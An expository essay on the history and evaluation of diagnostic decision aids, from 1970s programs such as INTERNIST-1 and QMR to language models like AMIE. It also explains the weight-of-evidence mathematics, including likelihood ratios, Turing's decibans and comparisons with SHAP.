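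This reply is fair about the order of events, but a doctor who feels sure has little reason to open the tool. Feeling sure is also a poor guide to which cases need checking. Elstein and Schwarz note that where a rash appears on the body affects the diagnosis even when the location should be irrelevant. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, clinicians wrongly left out fewer diagnoses after a program suggested some, in both easy and hard cases, though they were more willing to change their minds in the hard ones.

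### Can a description of reasoning pick the right aid?

Even a perfect account of how doctors think would not show which tool improves their decisions, because their reasoning includes mistakes. Elstein and Schwarz note that doctors read findings as fitting a single hypothesis, forget facts that contradict a favoured one, and discount negative results. A tool that followed these habits would let a doctor look up the favoured diagnosis and read only the evidence for it.

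Miller's design counters this by showing the evidence against a hypothesis next to the evidence for it. Klein found that good decision makers look for both. The premise is therefore more an ideal based on the best decision makers than a description of how people generally reason. Showing both kinds of evidence may be the tool's most useful feature, and also the one that fits most people's habits least.

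An aid also does not have to resemble natural reasoning to be usable. Probably only a minority of doctors use Bayes' rule to revise their opinions in daily practice, but Elstein and Schwarz report that medical students quickly learn to use a computer chart that does the calculation for them.

Studies of reasoning are more useful for showing where it breaks down, which suggests what an aid might supply. A doctor who never thinks of the mucus plug may need a longer list of possibilities. One who misreads the signs may need a more accurate reading of them, and one who keeps repeating the same treatment may need a prompt to try the next test. To test these guesses, researchers have to give some people the aid and others a plain recommendation, then compare their decisions.

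## What did early diagnostic programs teach?

Researchers were testing decision aids on hospital patients about fifty years before Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI. They had to decide whether a program should give a single diagnosis, list the possibilities or comment on what the doctor already had in mind. By the late 1980s they had built all three kinds, but few doctors used them.

### Abdominal pain in Leeds

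In 1971 the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and colleagues tested a program on patients who came to the General Infirmary in Leeds with sudden abdominal pain. A doctor recorded each patient's symptoms and signs, and the program used Bayes' rule and data on past patients to calculate the probability of each of seven diagnoses, including appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder and pain with no apparent cause. De Dombal's group likened the program to a stethoscope, which people don't generally think of as making a diagnosis.

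Over 11 months, the program's most probable diagnosis was right for 91.8% of 304 patients. The most senior doctor on each case was right for 79.6%. Those doctors misdiagnosed pain with no apparent cause as appendicitis in 27 patients, compared with six for the program.

The researchers kept the program's answers from the doctors, so these figures don't show that it helped anyone. But the doctors' own results improved during the trial. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported in 1974 that the share of appendixes that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, then rose back towards its old level after the trial ended. They suggested that the doctors had benefited from constant feedback and from having to give a computer exact answers.

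*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a much larger trial, which measured how much the computer itself contributed. It compared 4,075 patients seen before the program arrived with 12,662 seen afterwards, across eight hospitals. The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after. Part of the rise came from doctors committing to a diagnosis more often, because the study counted a missing diagnosis as an error. The share of patients without one fell from 14.0% to 2.0%.

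Four of the hospitals divided their doctors into groups that received different parts of the package. A standard paper form, which made doctors ask every patient the same questions, raised accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7% without a computer. Adding the computer raised it to 64.8%. More than half of the gain came from the form, although a comparison with an earlier period can't rule out that other changes in the hospitals contributed.

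The program's own accuracy also fell when it was used beyond its original hospital. In the 1986 trial, its leading diagnosis matched the final one in 68.2% of the cases that doctors ran through it. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested it on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. It was right 48% to 59% of the time, while the doctors were right 65% of the time. Sutton concluded that programs of this type had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. Accuracy probably fell because such a program depends on the findings a doctor enters. Registrars, who already have some years of training, examined the patients in the first Leeds test, whereas the 1986 trial relied on more junior doctors.

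### INTERNIST-1 and its score

In the early 1970s, the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople set out at the University of Pittsburgh to build a diagnostic program covering all of internal medicine. Randolph Miller (not the Tim Miller of evaluative AI) joined them as a medical student. Pople analysed how Myers thought aloud about hard cases, and the team built INTERNIST-1, which could work from a full case history to one or more diagnoses.

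In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) describe how it worked. The program held profiles of more than 500 diseases, which had taken 15 person-years to write. Each profile lists the findings that can occur with the disease and rates each one twice. Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, measures how strongly the finding suggests the disease. Frequency, from 1 to 5, measures how often patients with the disease have the finding. Every finding also has an import from 1 to 5, which measures how much it needs explaining whatever the disease. The program converts these ratings into points:

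| Rating | Evoking strength: gained if the finding is present | Frequency: lost if the finding is absent | Import: lost if the disease doesn't explain the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | n/a | n/a |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| 5 | 80 | 30 | 40 |

An example patient has jaundice, a raised liver enzyme, a poor appetite, thickened joints, spider angiomata (small spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin) and a long history of alcoholism, but no fever. The ratings below come from the program's profile of alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by drinking, except for the import of the thickened joints, which is assumed here to be 3. The example omits age and sex.

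| Finding | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic alcoholism | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Spider angiomata | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Raised liver enzyme | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Jaundice | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Poor appetite | Evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| No fever | Frequency 4 | −15 |
| Thickened joints, unexplained | Import 3 | −10 |
| **Total** | | **+10** |

The program compares the leading disease's total, here 10, with the totals of rivals that could explain the same findings, and settles on the leader only if it is at least 90 points ahead. If another liver disease scored −15 for this patient, the gap would be only 25, so the program would ask questions that might separate the two. A liver biopsy could help by showing whether a certain kind of white blood cell surrounds the liver's small vessels, a feature with an evoking strength of 3 and a frequency of 5. The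 score would rise to 30 if the biopsy showed this feature and fall to −20 if it didn't, because nearly everyone with alcoholic hepatitis has it.

The scoring is easy to follow, but the numbers are doctors' judgments based on the literature. They are not likelihood ratios, which divide the probability of a finding under one hypothesis by its probability under a stated alternative. The scoring also counts some evidence twice. For example, someone with too much processed bilirubin, a yellow pigment, in the blood will usually have it in the urine too, and alcoholic hepatitis gains 10 points for each finding.

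For every disease it considered, INTERNIST-1 kept four lists: the patient's findings that the disease explains, the patient's findings it doesn't explain, the expected findings the patient lacks, and the findings nobody has checked. An evaluative system would show a doctor much the same lists. INTERNIST-1 displayed which findings its leading diagnosis explained, but it used the lists mainly to compute a score and reach a diagnosis.

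Miller and colleagues tested those verdicts on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. They left out cases involving a disease the program had no profile for. Of the 43 major diagnoses, INTERNIST-1 got 25 right, including those where the correct disease topped its list but the program had not settled on a diagnosis. The hospital's doctors got 28 by the same standard, and the experts who discussed the cases for the journal got 35. The result was impressive for a simple points system, but the team judged the program too unreliable to use on patients.

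INTERNIST-1's most frequent fault was attributing findings to the wrong disease, which it did six times. Once it settled on a diagnosis, it set aside every finding that the disease could explain. Its design built in premature closure, because it could not withdraw the diagnosis if contradictory evidence turned up later.

### Commenting on the doctor's own plan

Perry Miller took a different approach with ATTENDING, a program that critiqued an anaesthetist's plan for anaesthetising a patient. In *Medical Plan-Analysis*, Perry Miller (1983) argued that programs that imitate a doctor's decision process end up trying to tell doctors how to practise. A critique avoids this, and may avoid some of the legal trouble it brings.

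The critique dealt mainly with risks and the trade-offs between them, which are common in anaesthesia. For example, a patient who needs emergency surgery may have eaten recently, which is a reason to insert a breathing tube quickly to keep food from the stomach out of the lungs. But if the patient also has asthma, the tube may set off an attack. A plan that is reasonable for one risk can be dangerous for the other, and a recommendation alone wouldn't show that conflict. *Medical Plan-Analysis* also reports that the program was in experimental use for teaching trainee anaesthetists, which suits it because trainees have to work out a plan anyway.

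ATTENDING had what researchers now call a judgment-first workflow, because the doctor committed to a plan before seeing any output from the program. This prevents the doctor from anchoring on the program's answer, but the doctor can still anchor on their own bad plan, and the comments are useful only if the plan is good enough to be worth improving. A critique that names a safer drug is also a recommendation, although it comes after the doctor has made a plan.

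### From the oracle to the list

Randolph Miller eventually gave up on INTERNIST-1's approach, in which a baffled doctor hands over all the facts and waits for the answer. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that early developers had been over-ambitious in choosing this "oracle" model, and that this helped to explain why doctors had not taken up the programs. Miller (2010) wrote in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference* that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case, so they need help with only part of the problem.

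The replacement, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), ran on a personal computer and used the same disease profiles. It worked more like a reference book with limited reasoning ability. A doctor could ask which findings best confirm lupus, which diseases resemble gout, or what might explain a few symptoms. QMR could also compare two diseases directly.

One QMR function let the doctor propose a diagnosis, then listed the patient's findings that the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that were missing, and the unchecked findings that would be good to check next. This was hypothesis-driven support, though it wasn't called that, more than thirty years before Miller's 2023 paper. It also met the need, shown by the anaesthetists' blocked tube, for a tool that suggests the next test.

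Other programs of the period mostly produced lists of possible diseases. DXplain, from Massachusetts General Hospital, has been in use since 1986, according to *Data Processing and Text Mining Technologies on Electronic Medical Records*. It ranks diseases by a rough stand-in for probability and shows which findings support each one and which do not fit. Iliad estimates the probability of each disease with Bayes' rule and can suggest what to check next.

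A program can list possible diagnoses instead of giving just one, but the list can be so long that the reader has to decide where to stop. When a user entered a fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red blood cell count, QMR returned 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart lining ranked first.

### How good were the lists?

In *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) tested QMR, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases from real patients and listed the diagnoses they considered reasonable. Depending on the program, the correct diagnosis was on the program's list in 52% to 71% of cases. On average, only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses on a list were relevant, and each program missed more than half of the diagnoses the experts had listed.

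However, each program added about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant. So the lists were useful to physicians who could pick these out from mostly poor suggestions. Berner and colleagues recommended the programs for those physicians, though other physicians presumably need a list more.

None of this shows what happens when doctors use the programs themselves. Arthur Elstein, whose early studies of diagnosis had described doctors testing hypotheses, helped run an experiment on this. In *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, Friedman, Elstein and colleagues (1999) recruited 216 people at three medical centres: 72 senior physicians, 72 residents and 72 final-year students. After training, each person listed possible diagnoses for each of nine difficult cases, then consulted Iliad or QMR and wrote a new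 list.

The right diagnosis was on 39.5% of the lists before the consultation and 45.4% afterwards. The consultation led people to add it in 232 cases, about 20% of those where they had missed it. But it also led them to drop it in 117 cases, about 15% of those where they had listed it, so lists can mislead people just as recommendations can.

Students gained more than residents and senior physicians, which fits the idea that such a tool is more useful to people with less knowledge. QMR helped more than Iliad. But nobody reconsidered a case without consulting a program, so part of the gain may have come from thinking about the case again.

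A much simpler aid did about as well as Iliad and QMR. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* describes a randomised trial in which family doctors who saw a list of possible diagnoses early in a simulated consultation improved their accuracy by about 6 percentage points. The same article recalculates the gain from Iliad and QMR with students excluded, and gets 4.4 points.

### Typing, time and non-use

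The largest obstacle was the effort of using the programs. An INTERNIST-1 consultation took 60 to 90 minutes, by Randolph Miller's account. The user had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary of several thousand findings, enter the findings that applied, and watch the program work. The program accepted "Abdomen pain right upper quadrant" but might not accept a doctor's own wording. Users also had to connect to a computer at Stanford, which required a special account.

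QMR cut the wait to seconds or minutes, but doctors needed training to use it. When the team demonstrated it at meetings of the American College of Physicians, highly capable doctors could not use it productively after a one-hour lecture. They expected functions it didn't have and didn't know about some of the functions it had. Those who became regular users had sat down with an experienced colleague and entered their own problems. Randolph Miller suspects that QMR's sales later faltered because of poor training. It is no longer sold. Miller's 1994 review, *Medical diagnostic decision-support systems*, found no single diagnostic system in widespread use, though it called this a misleading measure of the field's progress.

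Doctors used the computer more in the 1986 abdominal pain trial, but only with extra staff. They obtained its analysis in 75.1% of the cases where the researchers encouraged it. They operated the computer themselves in 44.5% and left it to a research assistant in most of the rest. Of the 76 doctors who answered a survey, 30.3% said the system took too much time when they were busy, but nearly all wanted it to be more widely available.

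People can welcome a tool and still not find time to use it. An evaluative system that shows evidence on request could have the same problem, because making the request is the step doctors skipped.

One way to spare doctors from typing in a patient's details again was to use what they had already recorded. Johan van der Lei's HyperCritic, from the Netherlands, read electronic medical records and commented on the decisions in them.

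### Language models and the differential

With language models, doctors no longer need the special vocabulary, since they can paste in a case as written. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, tested AMIE, a Google model tuned for diagnostic reasoning. They used 302 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had also supplied INTERNIST-1's test cases. Two of 20 clinicians read each case, and each wrote a differential diagnosis unaided. One then revised theirs using search engines and standard medical references, and the other revised theirs using the same resources and AMIE.

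McDuff and colleagues measured how often the right diagnosis appeared among the top ten. Unaided clinicians included it in 33.6% of cases in one comparison and 36.1% in another. Clinicians with search tools included it in 44.4% of cases, and those who also had AMIE included it in 51.7%. AMIE on its own included it in 59.1%.

The search group provides the comparison that the 1999 experiment lacked. Going over a case again with ordinary tools added roughly eight points, so a second look quite possibly explains much of the apparent benefit of Iliad and QMR. AMIE added about seven points more than the ordinary tools did.

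The clinicians with AMIE still did worse than AMIE alone, so they probably left out some correct diagnoses that it could have given them. This is the under-reliance problem again, with a tool that offers a list and leaves the choice to the user. The cases also make any such tool look better than it is, because a published case report contains findings that somebody has already judged worth mentioning.

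Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) covers two *Nature* studies of newer systems. MIRA, an AI agent that works inside electronic health records, made the right diagnosis in nearly 88% of cases, compared with 78% for a panel of physicians. AMIE matched or outperformed 21 primary care physicians across 100 simulated cases with several visits each. Both studies compared the model with doctors, so they don't show whether doctors make better decisions with its help.

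Results for general-purpose models are less favorable. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* (2026) describes a 2025 test of 21 such models, in which researchers revealed the details of 29 standard cases in stages. The models often made mistakes in building the differential. Newer models have since replaced them, but the staged design is closer to real practice, where doctors have to list possible diagnoses before they have most of the facts.

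Doctors don't always want a diagnosis from a model, even when it can read the patient's record. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (2025), physicians used a model built into their records system for differential diagnosis in 25.1% of cases and to look up facts, such as earlier test results, in 29.2%. When one physician asked it to explain a patient's falling blood oxygen, it listed several possibilities, including tuberculosis, which the team had not considered.

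## How can a program measure evidence for and against a hypothesis?

INTERNIST-1 gave alcoholic hepatitis 10 points for spider angiomata because its developers judged the finding to be worth about that much. A program can instead use probability theory to calculate such points from data, by comparing how often a finding occurs when a hypothesis is true with how often it occurs when some alternative is true.

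### From Bayes' rule to a running total

Alan Turing explained the calculation in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime paper that became public only long after his death. Suppose one man in five dies of heart failure. Two-thirds of those men die in bed, but only a quarter of men who die of other causes do. (Turing admitted that these figures were probably wrong.) Of every 60 men, 12 die of heart failure, 8 of them in bed, and 48 die of other causes, 12 of them in bed. So 8 of the 20 men who die in bed die of heart failure, and the probability that a man who died in bed died of heart failure is 40%.

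The likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the alternative is true. Here it is 2/3 divided by 1/4, or about 2.7. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. Odds are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite, so a starting probability of 1 in 5 is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The updated odds are 0.25 times 2.7, or about 0.67, which is a probability of 0.67/1.67, or 40% again.

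This works because of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after a finding E:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

The same rule holds for the alternative. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E), which leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where "prior" means before the finding and "posterior" means after it. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so

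log of posterior odds = log of prior odds + log of likelihood ratio

The last term is the weight of evidence. It is positive if the finding supports the hypothesis, negative if the finding counts against it, and zero if the finding is equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true.

The absence of a finding also has a weight, usually different in size from the weight of its presence. The urine test in the Danish survey was positive in 80% of infected patients and 40% of uninfected ones, so a positive result has a ratio of 2. A negative result occurs in 20% of infected patients and 60% of uninfected ones, a ratio of one-third, so it is stronger evidence against infection than a positive result is for it.

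The statistician I. J. Good, a leading promoter of this measure, argued in his survey *Weight of Evidence* that it is the only sensible one. He required that the weight depend only on the probability of the evidence under the hypothesis and under its opposite, that the final probability depend only on the weight and the starting probability, and that the weights of separate pieces of evidence add up. Only the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of the evidence meets all three conditions, apart from the choice of unit.

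Good showed why a simpler measure, the rise in the hypothesis's probability, fails. A rise of 25 percentage points can take a hypothesis from 50% to 75% or from 75% to certainty, but the second change surely requires far more evidence. A hypothesis that starts at 90% cannot rise by 25 points.

### Turing's units

Good was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, as they helped break the German navy's Enigma cipher. In one of their methods, Banburismus, the codebreakers recorded scores for and against each guess on large sheets of paper printed in the town of Banbury. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979), Good recalls that Turing named the unit the ban after the town. One ban is a likelihood ratio of 10, and a deciban is a tenth of a ban. Likelihood ratios of 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 and 20 are about 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 13 decibans.

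Suppose someone may have loaded a die so that it lands on six a third of the time. A six is twice as likely with the loaded die as with a fair one, so each six adds about 3 decibans to the evidence for loading. A throw that isn't a six is 0.8 times as likely with the loaded die (2/3 compared with 5/6), so it subtracts about 1. If 20 throws include seven sixes, the total is 21 − 13 = 8 decibans, which means the result is about 6 times as likely with the loaded die as with a fair one. Good thought a deciban was roughly the smallest change in evidence that a person could notice.

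*J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) traces the likelihood ratio to Johann Lambert in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777, long before Turing used it. Charles Sanders Peirce, whose account of abductive reasoning Miller borrowed, used the phrase "weight of evidence" in 1878. Turing replied "I suppose so" when Good pointed out that his method was essentially Bayes' theorem.

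Good expected the deciban to eventually improve the judgments of doctors, lawyers and other citizens. Doctors and lawyers do not use the unit, but forensic statisticians have adopted the ratio behind it, the Bayes factor. In *The Bayes' factor*, Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2021) call this ratio the best measure of the value of evidence in court.

### Three findings and an unlikely disease

Suppose 10% of patients like this one have a certain disease, and the doctor records three independent findings with likelihood ratios of 4, 0.5 and 3. The odds of disease start at 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

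| | Likelihood ratio | Weight in decibans | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any findings | | −9.5 (prior) | 0.11 | 10% |
| After finding 1 | 4 | +6.0 | 0.44 | 31% |
| After finding 2 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 0.22 | 18% |
| After finding 3 | 3 | +4.8 | 0.67 | 40% |

The order of the findings doesn't affect the result. Their combined ratio is 4 × 0.5 × 3 = 6, which clearly favors the disease. The patient still probably doesn't have it, because a disease this uncommon needs a ratio above 9 to be more likely than not. The same findings would raise a starting probability of 50% to 86%, and one of 1% to only 6%.

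A screen like Miller's mock-up doesn't show the starting probability. A doctor who sees two findings for the disease and one against it could easily conclude that the disease is likely. Ignoring the starting probability is a common error, which psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

Choosing the starting probability is also hard because it depends on which group the person is placed in. In Good's example of a criminal trial, the accused has a much smaller initial probability of guilt when treated as a random person in the world than as a resident of the village where the crime took place. Likewise, a disease might affect 1% of people who see a family doctor and 10% of those the doctor sends to a specialist. Good suggested that people estimate the odds partway through the evidence, when they may have a better feel for them, and then weigh only the remaining evidence so that they don't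 count the early evidence twice.

Correctly calculated evidence can still favor the false hypothesis. Turing studied a model in which the total weight of evidence follows a bell curve across cases, with a standard deviation in decibans of about three times the square root of the average. Evidence that averages 16 decibans, a ratio of 40, therefore has a standard deviation of 12 and favors the false hypothesis in about one case in eleven. Good (2003) calls this "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics" in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*.

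### Explaining a classifier

*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) uses weight of evidence to explain the predictions of machine-learning classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. The method starts from the classifier's answer, such as flu, and rules out the alternatives in stages, with a chart for each. The first chart might show how each symptom favors viral diseases over bacterial ones, and the second how it favors flu over the other viral diseases. Each chart has a bar for every symptom, or for groups of symptoms such as "respiratory", and shows the prior odds separately from the evidence.

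In one of their examples, a classifier sorted news articles into six categories and put one article under "world". The log of the prior odds was −1.09, a probability of about 25%. The article's features had a total weight of 5.69. Adding this to the prior gives 4.60, a probability of 99%. These figures use natural logarithms, so a ratio of 10 has a weight of 2.3.

Most classifiers estimate the probability of a disease given the symptoms, but this calculation requires the likelihood, which is the probability of the symptoms given the disease. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore estimate the likelihoods with a second model, which they fit to the classifier's predictions instead of the true answers.

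Calculating evidence from a classifier's labels is the right way to explain the classifier, but it can mislead someone who wants evidence about a patient. For example, if 60% of the lesions a classifier labels as melanoma itch, compared with 20% of the others, itching has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the label. But if real melanomas itch no more often than other lesions, the ratio for the disease is 1, so itching is not evidence for or against melanoma. Miller's distinction between explaining the case and explaining the software's advice applies here, even though the same kind of chart would show both.

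The researchers tested their method on ten machine-learning practitioners, who spent an average of 1.7 hours on a tutorial and a set of questions about the news classifier. Seven of the ten struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial, and most ignored them or used them wrongly. They still answered the later questions that depended on priors correctly, perhaps because the tool also displayed the final probabilities. Seven accurately explained how the classifier had ruled out the alternatives. Two answered wrongly because they confused a negative weight with a negative feature value.

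The study had no comparison group, and it tested whether people could read an explanation of a model, not whether they made better decisions. If data scientists struggle with priors after a 40-minute tutorial, a busy doctor probably will too.

### Seven grades of evidence

The tutorial translated the numbers into words:

| Likelihood ratio | Weight (natural logarithm) | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0 to 1.15 | Not worth mentioning |
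| 3 to 10 | 1.15 to 2.3 | Substantial |
| 10 to 100 | 2.3 to 4.61 | Strong |
| Over 100 | Over 4.61 | Decisive |

Negative weights have the same bands, for evidence against the hypothesis. Weak evidence in either direction falls into one neutral band, so there are seven grades in all. Le and colleagues adopted these grades in their house-price study, naming them decisive, strong, or substantial against; not significant; and substantial, strong, or decisive in favor.

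Words are easier to read than logarithms, but the grades lose information. In the example of the 10% disease, the finding with a ratio of 4 counts as substantial evidence in favor. The findings with ratios of 0.5 and 3 are both graded "not significant", the latter because its weight of 1.10 falls just below the cut-off. The user would see one finding for the disease and none against it, even though the finding with a ratio of 0.5 halves the odds. Without that finding, the probability would be 57% instead of 40%. Several weak findings can also add up to a strong case. Five independent findings with a ratio of 2 have a combined ratio of 32, although each would be graded "not significant" alone.

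The base of the logarithm could also confuse participants. The tutorial gives the logarithm of 2 as about 0.30, which is correct in base 10, but its table of grades uses natural logarithms, where the value is 0.69. A participant who kept using base 10 would have given a ratio of 10 a weight of 1 and classed strong evidence as "not worth mentioning".

### Letting the user adjust the weights

Le and colleagues changed the method to suit evaluative AI. Their program calculates the evidence for every hypothesis, not just the one the classifier prefers. They also allow for users who know that some of the evidence is irrelevant. Their formula for the total weight of a hypothesis is

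total = γ₁ × w₁ + γ₂ × w₂ + … + γₙ × wₙ

where w₁ is the weight of evidence from the first finding and γ₁ (gamma) is the importance that the user gives it. For example, dense hair in a photograph of a skin lesion might have a high weight because of some accident in the training data. A dermatologist who knows that hair is irrelevant would in effect set its γ to 0. If a doctor did the same to the third finding in the example above, the probability would return to 18%.

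Setting γ to 0 or 1 leaves a finding out or keeps it in, which is consistent with Bayes' rule as long as the user has a good reason. Other values are harder to justify. A γ of 2 squares the likelihood ratio, so a user who considers a finding with a ratio of 4 "twice as important" treats it as though it had a ratio of 16. The measured weight should already reflect how well a finding distinguishes the hypotheses, so a user who also adjusts for importance may count that importance twice.

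### How it differs from SHAP

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is one of the most widely used ways to explain a prediction. It gives each feature a share of the difference between the model's prediction for this case and its average prediction. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and a feature's share is the average change in the prediction when it is revealed.

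The two methods give different answers for the same findings. The table shows the SHAP shares, in percentage points, for the three findings from the example, assuming a model that uses Bayes' rule correctly.

| Finding | Likelihood ratio | SHAP share, 10% disease | SHAP share, 1% disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +23.0 | +3.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −11.2 | −2.4 |
| 3 | 3 | +18.2 | +3.2 |
| Total change | 6 (combined) | +30 (10% to 40%) | +4.7 (1% to 5.7%) |

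The first finding is the same evidence in both columns, but its SHAP share is about six times as large for the more common disease. SHAP measures how far a finding moved a particular prediction, which depends on the starting probability and the other findings. The likelihood ratio measures how well the finding separates the hypotheses. SHAP suits someone checking a model, while the likelihood ratio suits someone weighing the finding alongside things the model doesn't know, such as how the lesion felt.

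The contrast is less sharp than these figures suggest, because SHAP can also split the log-odds instead of the probability. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues note that the methods are equivalent for some simple models, including logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to get the log-odds. In general the methods differ, and the same bar on a chart means different things depending on which one produced it.

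### Counting the same evidence twice

The weights can be added only if the findings are independent. Suppose a program lists a raised temperature and "feels feverish" as separate findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, but the second only records the first again. The program multiplies the ratios and gets 16, when the combined ratio should be 4. For the disease with a 10% prior probability, it would calculate a probability of 64% instead of 31%. INTERNIST-1 double-counted in the same way when it gave points for bilirubin in both the blood and the urine.

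Good's remedy is to weigh each finding given the ones already counted. An exact copy then has a ratio of 1 and a weight of zero, because anyone with the first finding is certain to have the second. A finding that partly overlaps with earlier ones has some weight, but less than it would alone. Fever and chills might each have a ratio of 4 on their own, but among patients who already have a fever, chills might be only 1.5 times as common in those with the disease as in those without it. Together, fever and chills then have a ratio of 4 × 1.5 = 6.

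This method is correct, but the ratio it shows for each symptom depends on the order in which the program considers them. If it starts with fever, fever gets a ratio of 4 and chills get 1.5, but if it starts with chills, the figures could be reversed. The total is the same either way, but a doctor comparing the bars would think one symptom mattered much more than the other.

The correct method also needs data on how findings occur together, but programs often assume independence instead. The simplest such approach, naive Bayes, treats findings as independent within each category. Le and colleagues used it for house prices, although better-built houses presumably tend to have better kitchens. A skin-cancer tool in *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) also uses a naive Bayes method, although two of its image features, "typical pigment network" and "regular pigmentation",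 probably overlap.

The tool sorted lesions about as accurately as the neural network it came from, but this doesn't show that it weighs the evidence correctly. If a program counted every finding twice, every total would double and the leading hypothesis would usually stay the same. However, the program would overstate the strength of the evidence, which is what an evaluative system shows the user.

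SHAP can avoid double counting if the model does. If the same finding appears twice, SHAP would split the 21-point rise from 10% to 31% evenly, giving each copy about 10 points.

Even when findings are independent within each disease, multiplying their ratios can give the wrong result if the alternative combines several diseases. Suppose A, B and C are equally likely. Fever occurs in 50% of patients with A, 90% with B and 10% with C, and a rash occurs in 50%, 10% and 90%. Half of all patients with B or C have a fever, and half have a rash, so each finding alone has a ratio of 1 for A and doesn't change its probability. But 25% of patients with A have both findings, compared with 9% of patients with B or C. Having both therefore has a ratio of 2.8 and raises the probability of A from 33% to 58%.

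*A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, a declassified note by Good, gives the exact condition for multiplying the ratios, which is that the findings are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Le and colleagues' formula compares each house price band with the other two combined by adding separate weights, so it can miss patterns like this one.

### Evidence against what?

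A finding can support a hypothesis in one clinic and count against it in another. Suppose a finding has a probability of 0.6 in patients with disease A, 0.8 with B and 0.1 with C. In a clinic where 10% of the patients without A have B and 90% have C, the probability of the finding without A is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. The ratio of the probability with A to the probability without it is 0.6/0.17, or about 3.5. In a clinic where 90% of the patients without A have B and 10% have C, the probability without A is 0.73, and the ratio is about 0.8.

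The patient and the diseases are the same in both clinics. The finding favors A over C by 6 to 1 and B over A by 4 to 3, so its overall effect on A depends on how common B is relative to C. It supports A as long as B makes up less than about 71% of the alternatives.

The table shows what happens to all three diseases if 10% of patients in both clinics have A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1, before the finding | 10% | 9% | 81% |
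| Clinic 1, after the finding | 28% | 34% | 38% |
| Clinic 2, before the finding | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| Clinic 2, after the finding | 8% | 90% | 1% |

In the first clinic, the finding is good evidence for A, with a ratio of 3.5, but A is still the least likely of the three. A doctor who looked only at A would see the finding in the "for" column and might never learn that it supports B even more.

The sign can also change during one consultation. A doctor in the first clinic might order a test that rules out C. B is then the only alternative, so a finding that supported A a few minutes earlier now counts against it, with a ratio of 0.75. This is correct, but it would look like a software fault to anyone who didn't know that the evidence for A depends on the alternatives.

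Good saw weights of evidence mainly as a way to compare two hypotheses, and suggested handling a longer list by comparing each hypothesis with every other. The likelihood ratio for two specific diseases doesn't depend on how common other diseases are. But the seven diagnoses on Miller's skin-lesion screen would require 21 comparisons.

Ruling out groups of alternatives in stages, as Alvarez-Melis and colleagues do, needs far fewer comparisons but requires choosing the groups. Some alternatives fall into natural groups, such as viral and bacterial diseases. When they don't, the method looks for the split that gives the strongest evidence for the group containing the classifier's answer, balanced against keeping the groups about equal in size. That makes sense for explaining why the classifier chose flu, but it would bias evaluative AI, because each comparison would be chosen partly to strengthen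 the case for the classifier's answer.

### What the screen should state

The interface has to show the alternative each time it presents evidence for a hypothesis. "Itching: evidence for basal cell carcinoma" should become "Itching: slightly more common in basal cell carcinoma than in melanoma". If the alternative is everything else, the interface should list the conditions that includes and the assumed frequency of each.

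Showing the underlying percentages may be simpler. If a doctor can see that a finding occurs in 60% of patients with A, 80% with B and 10% with C, they can compare any pair of diseases, and the program doesn't have to classify the finding as "for" or "against". The same screen should also show the starting probability of each disease. Practitioners had trouble with priors, so counts like Turing's might be easier to use, such as "of 20 men who die in bed, 8 died of heart failure".

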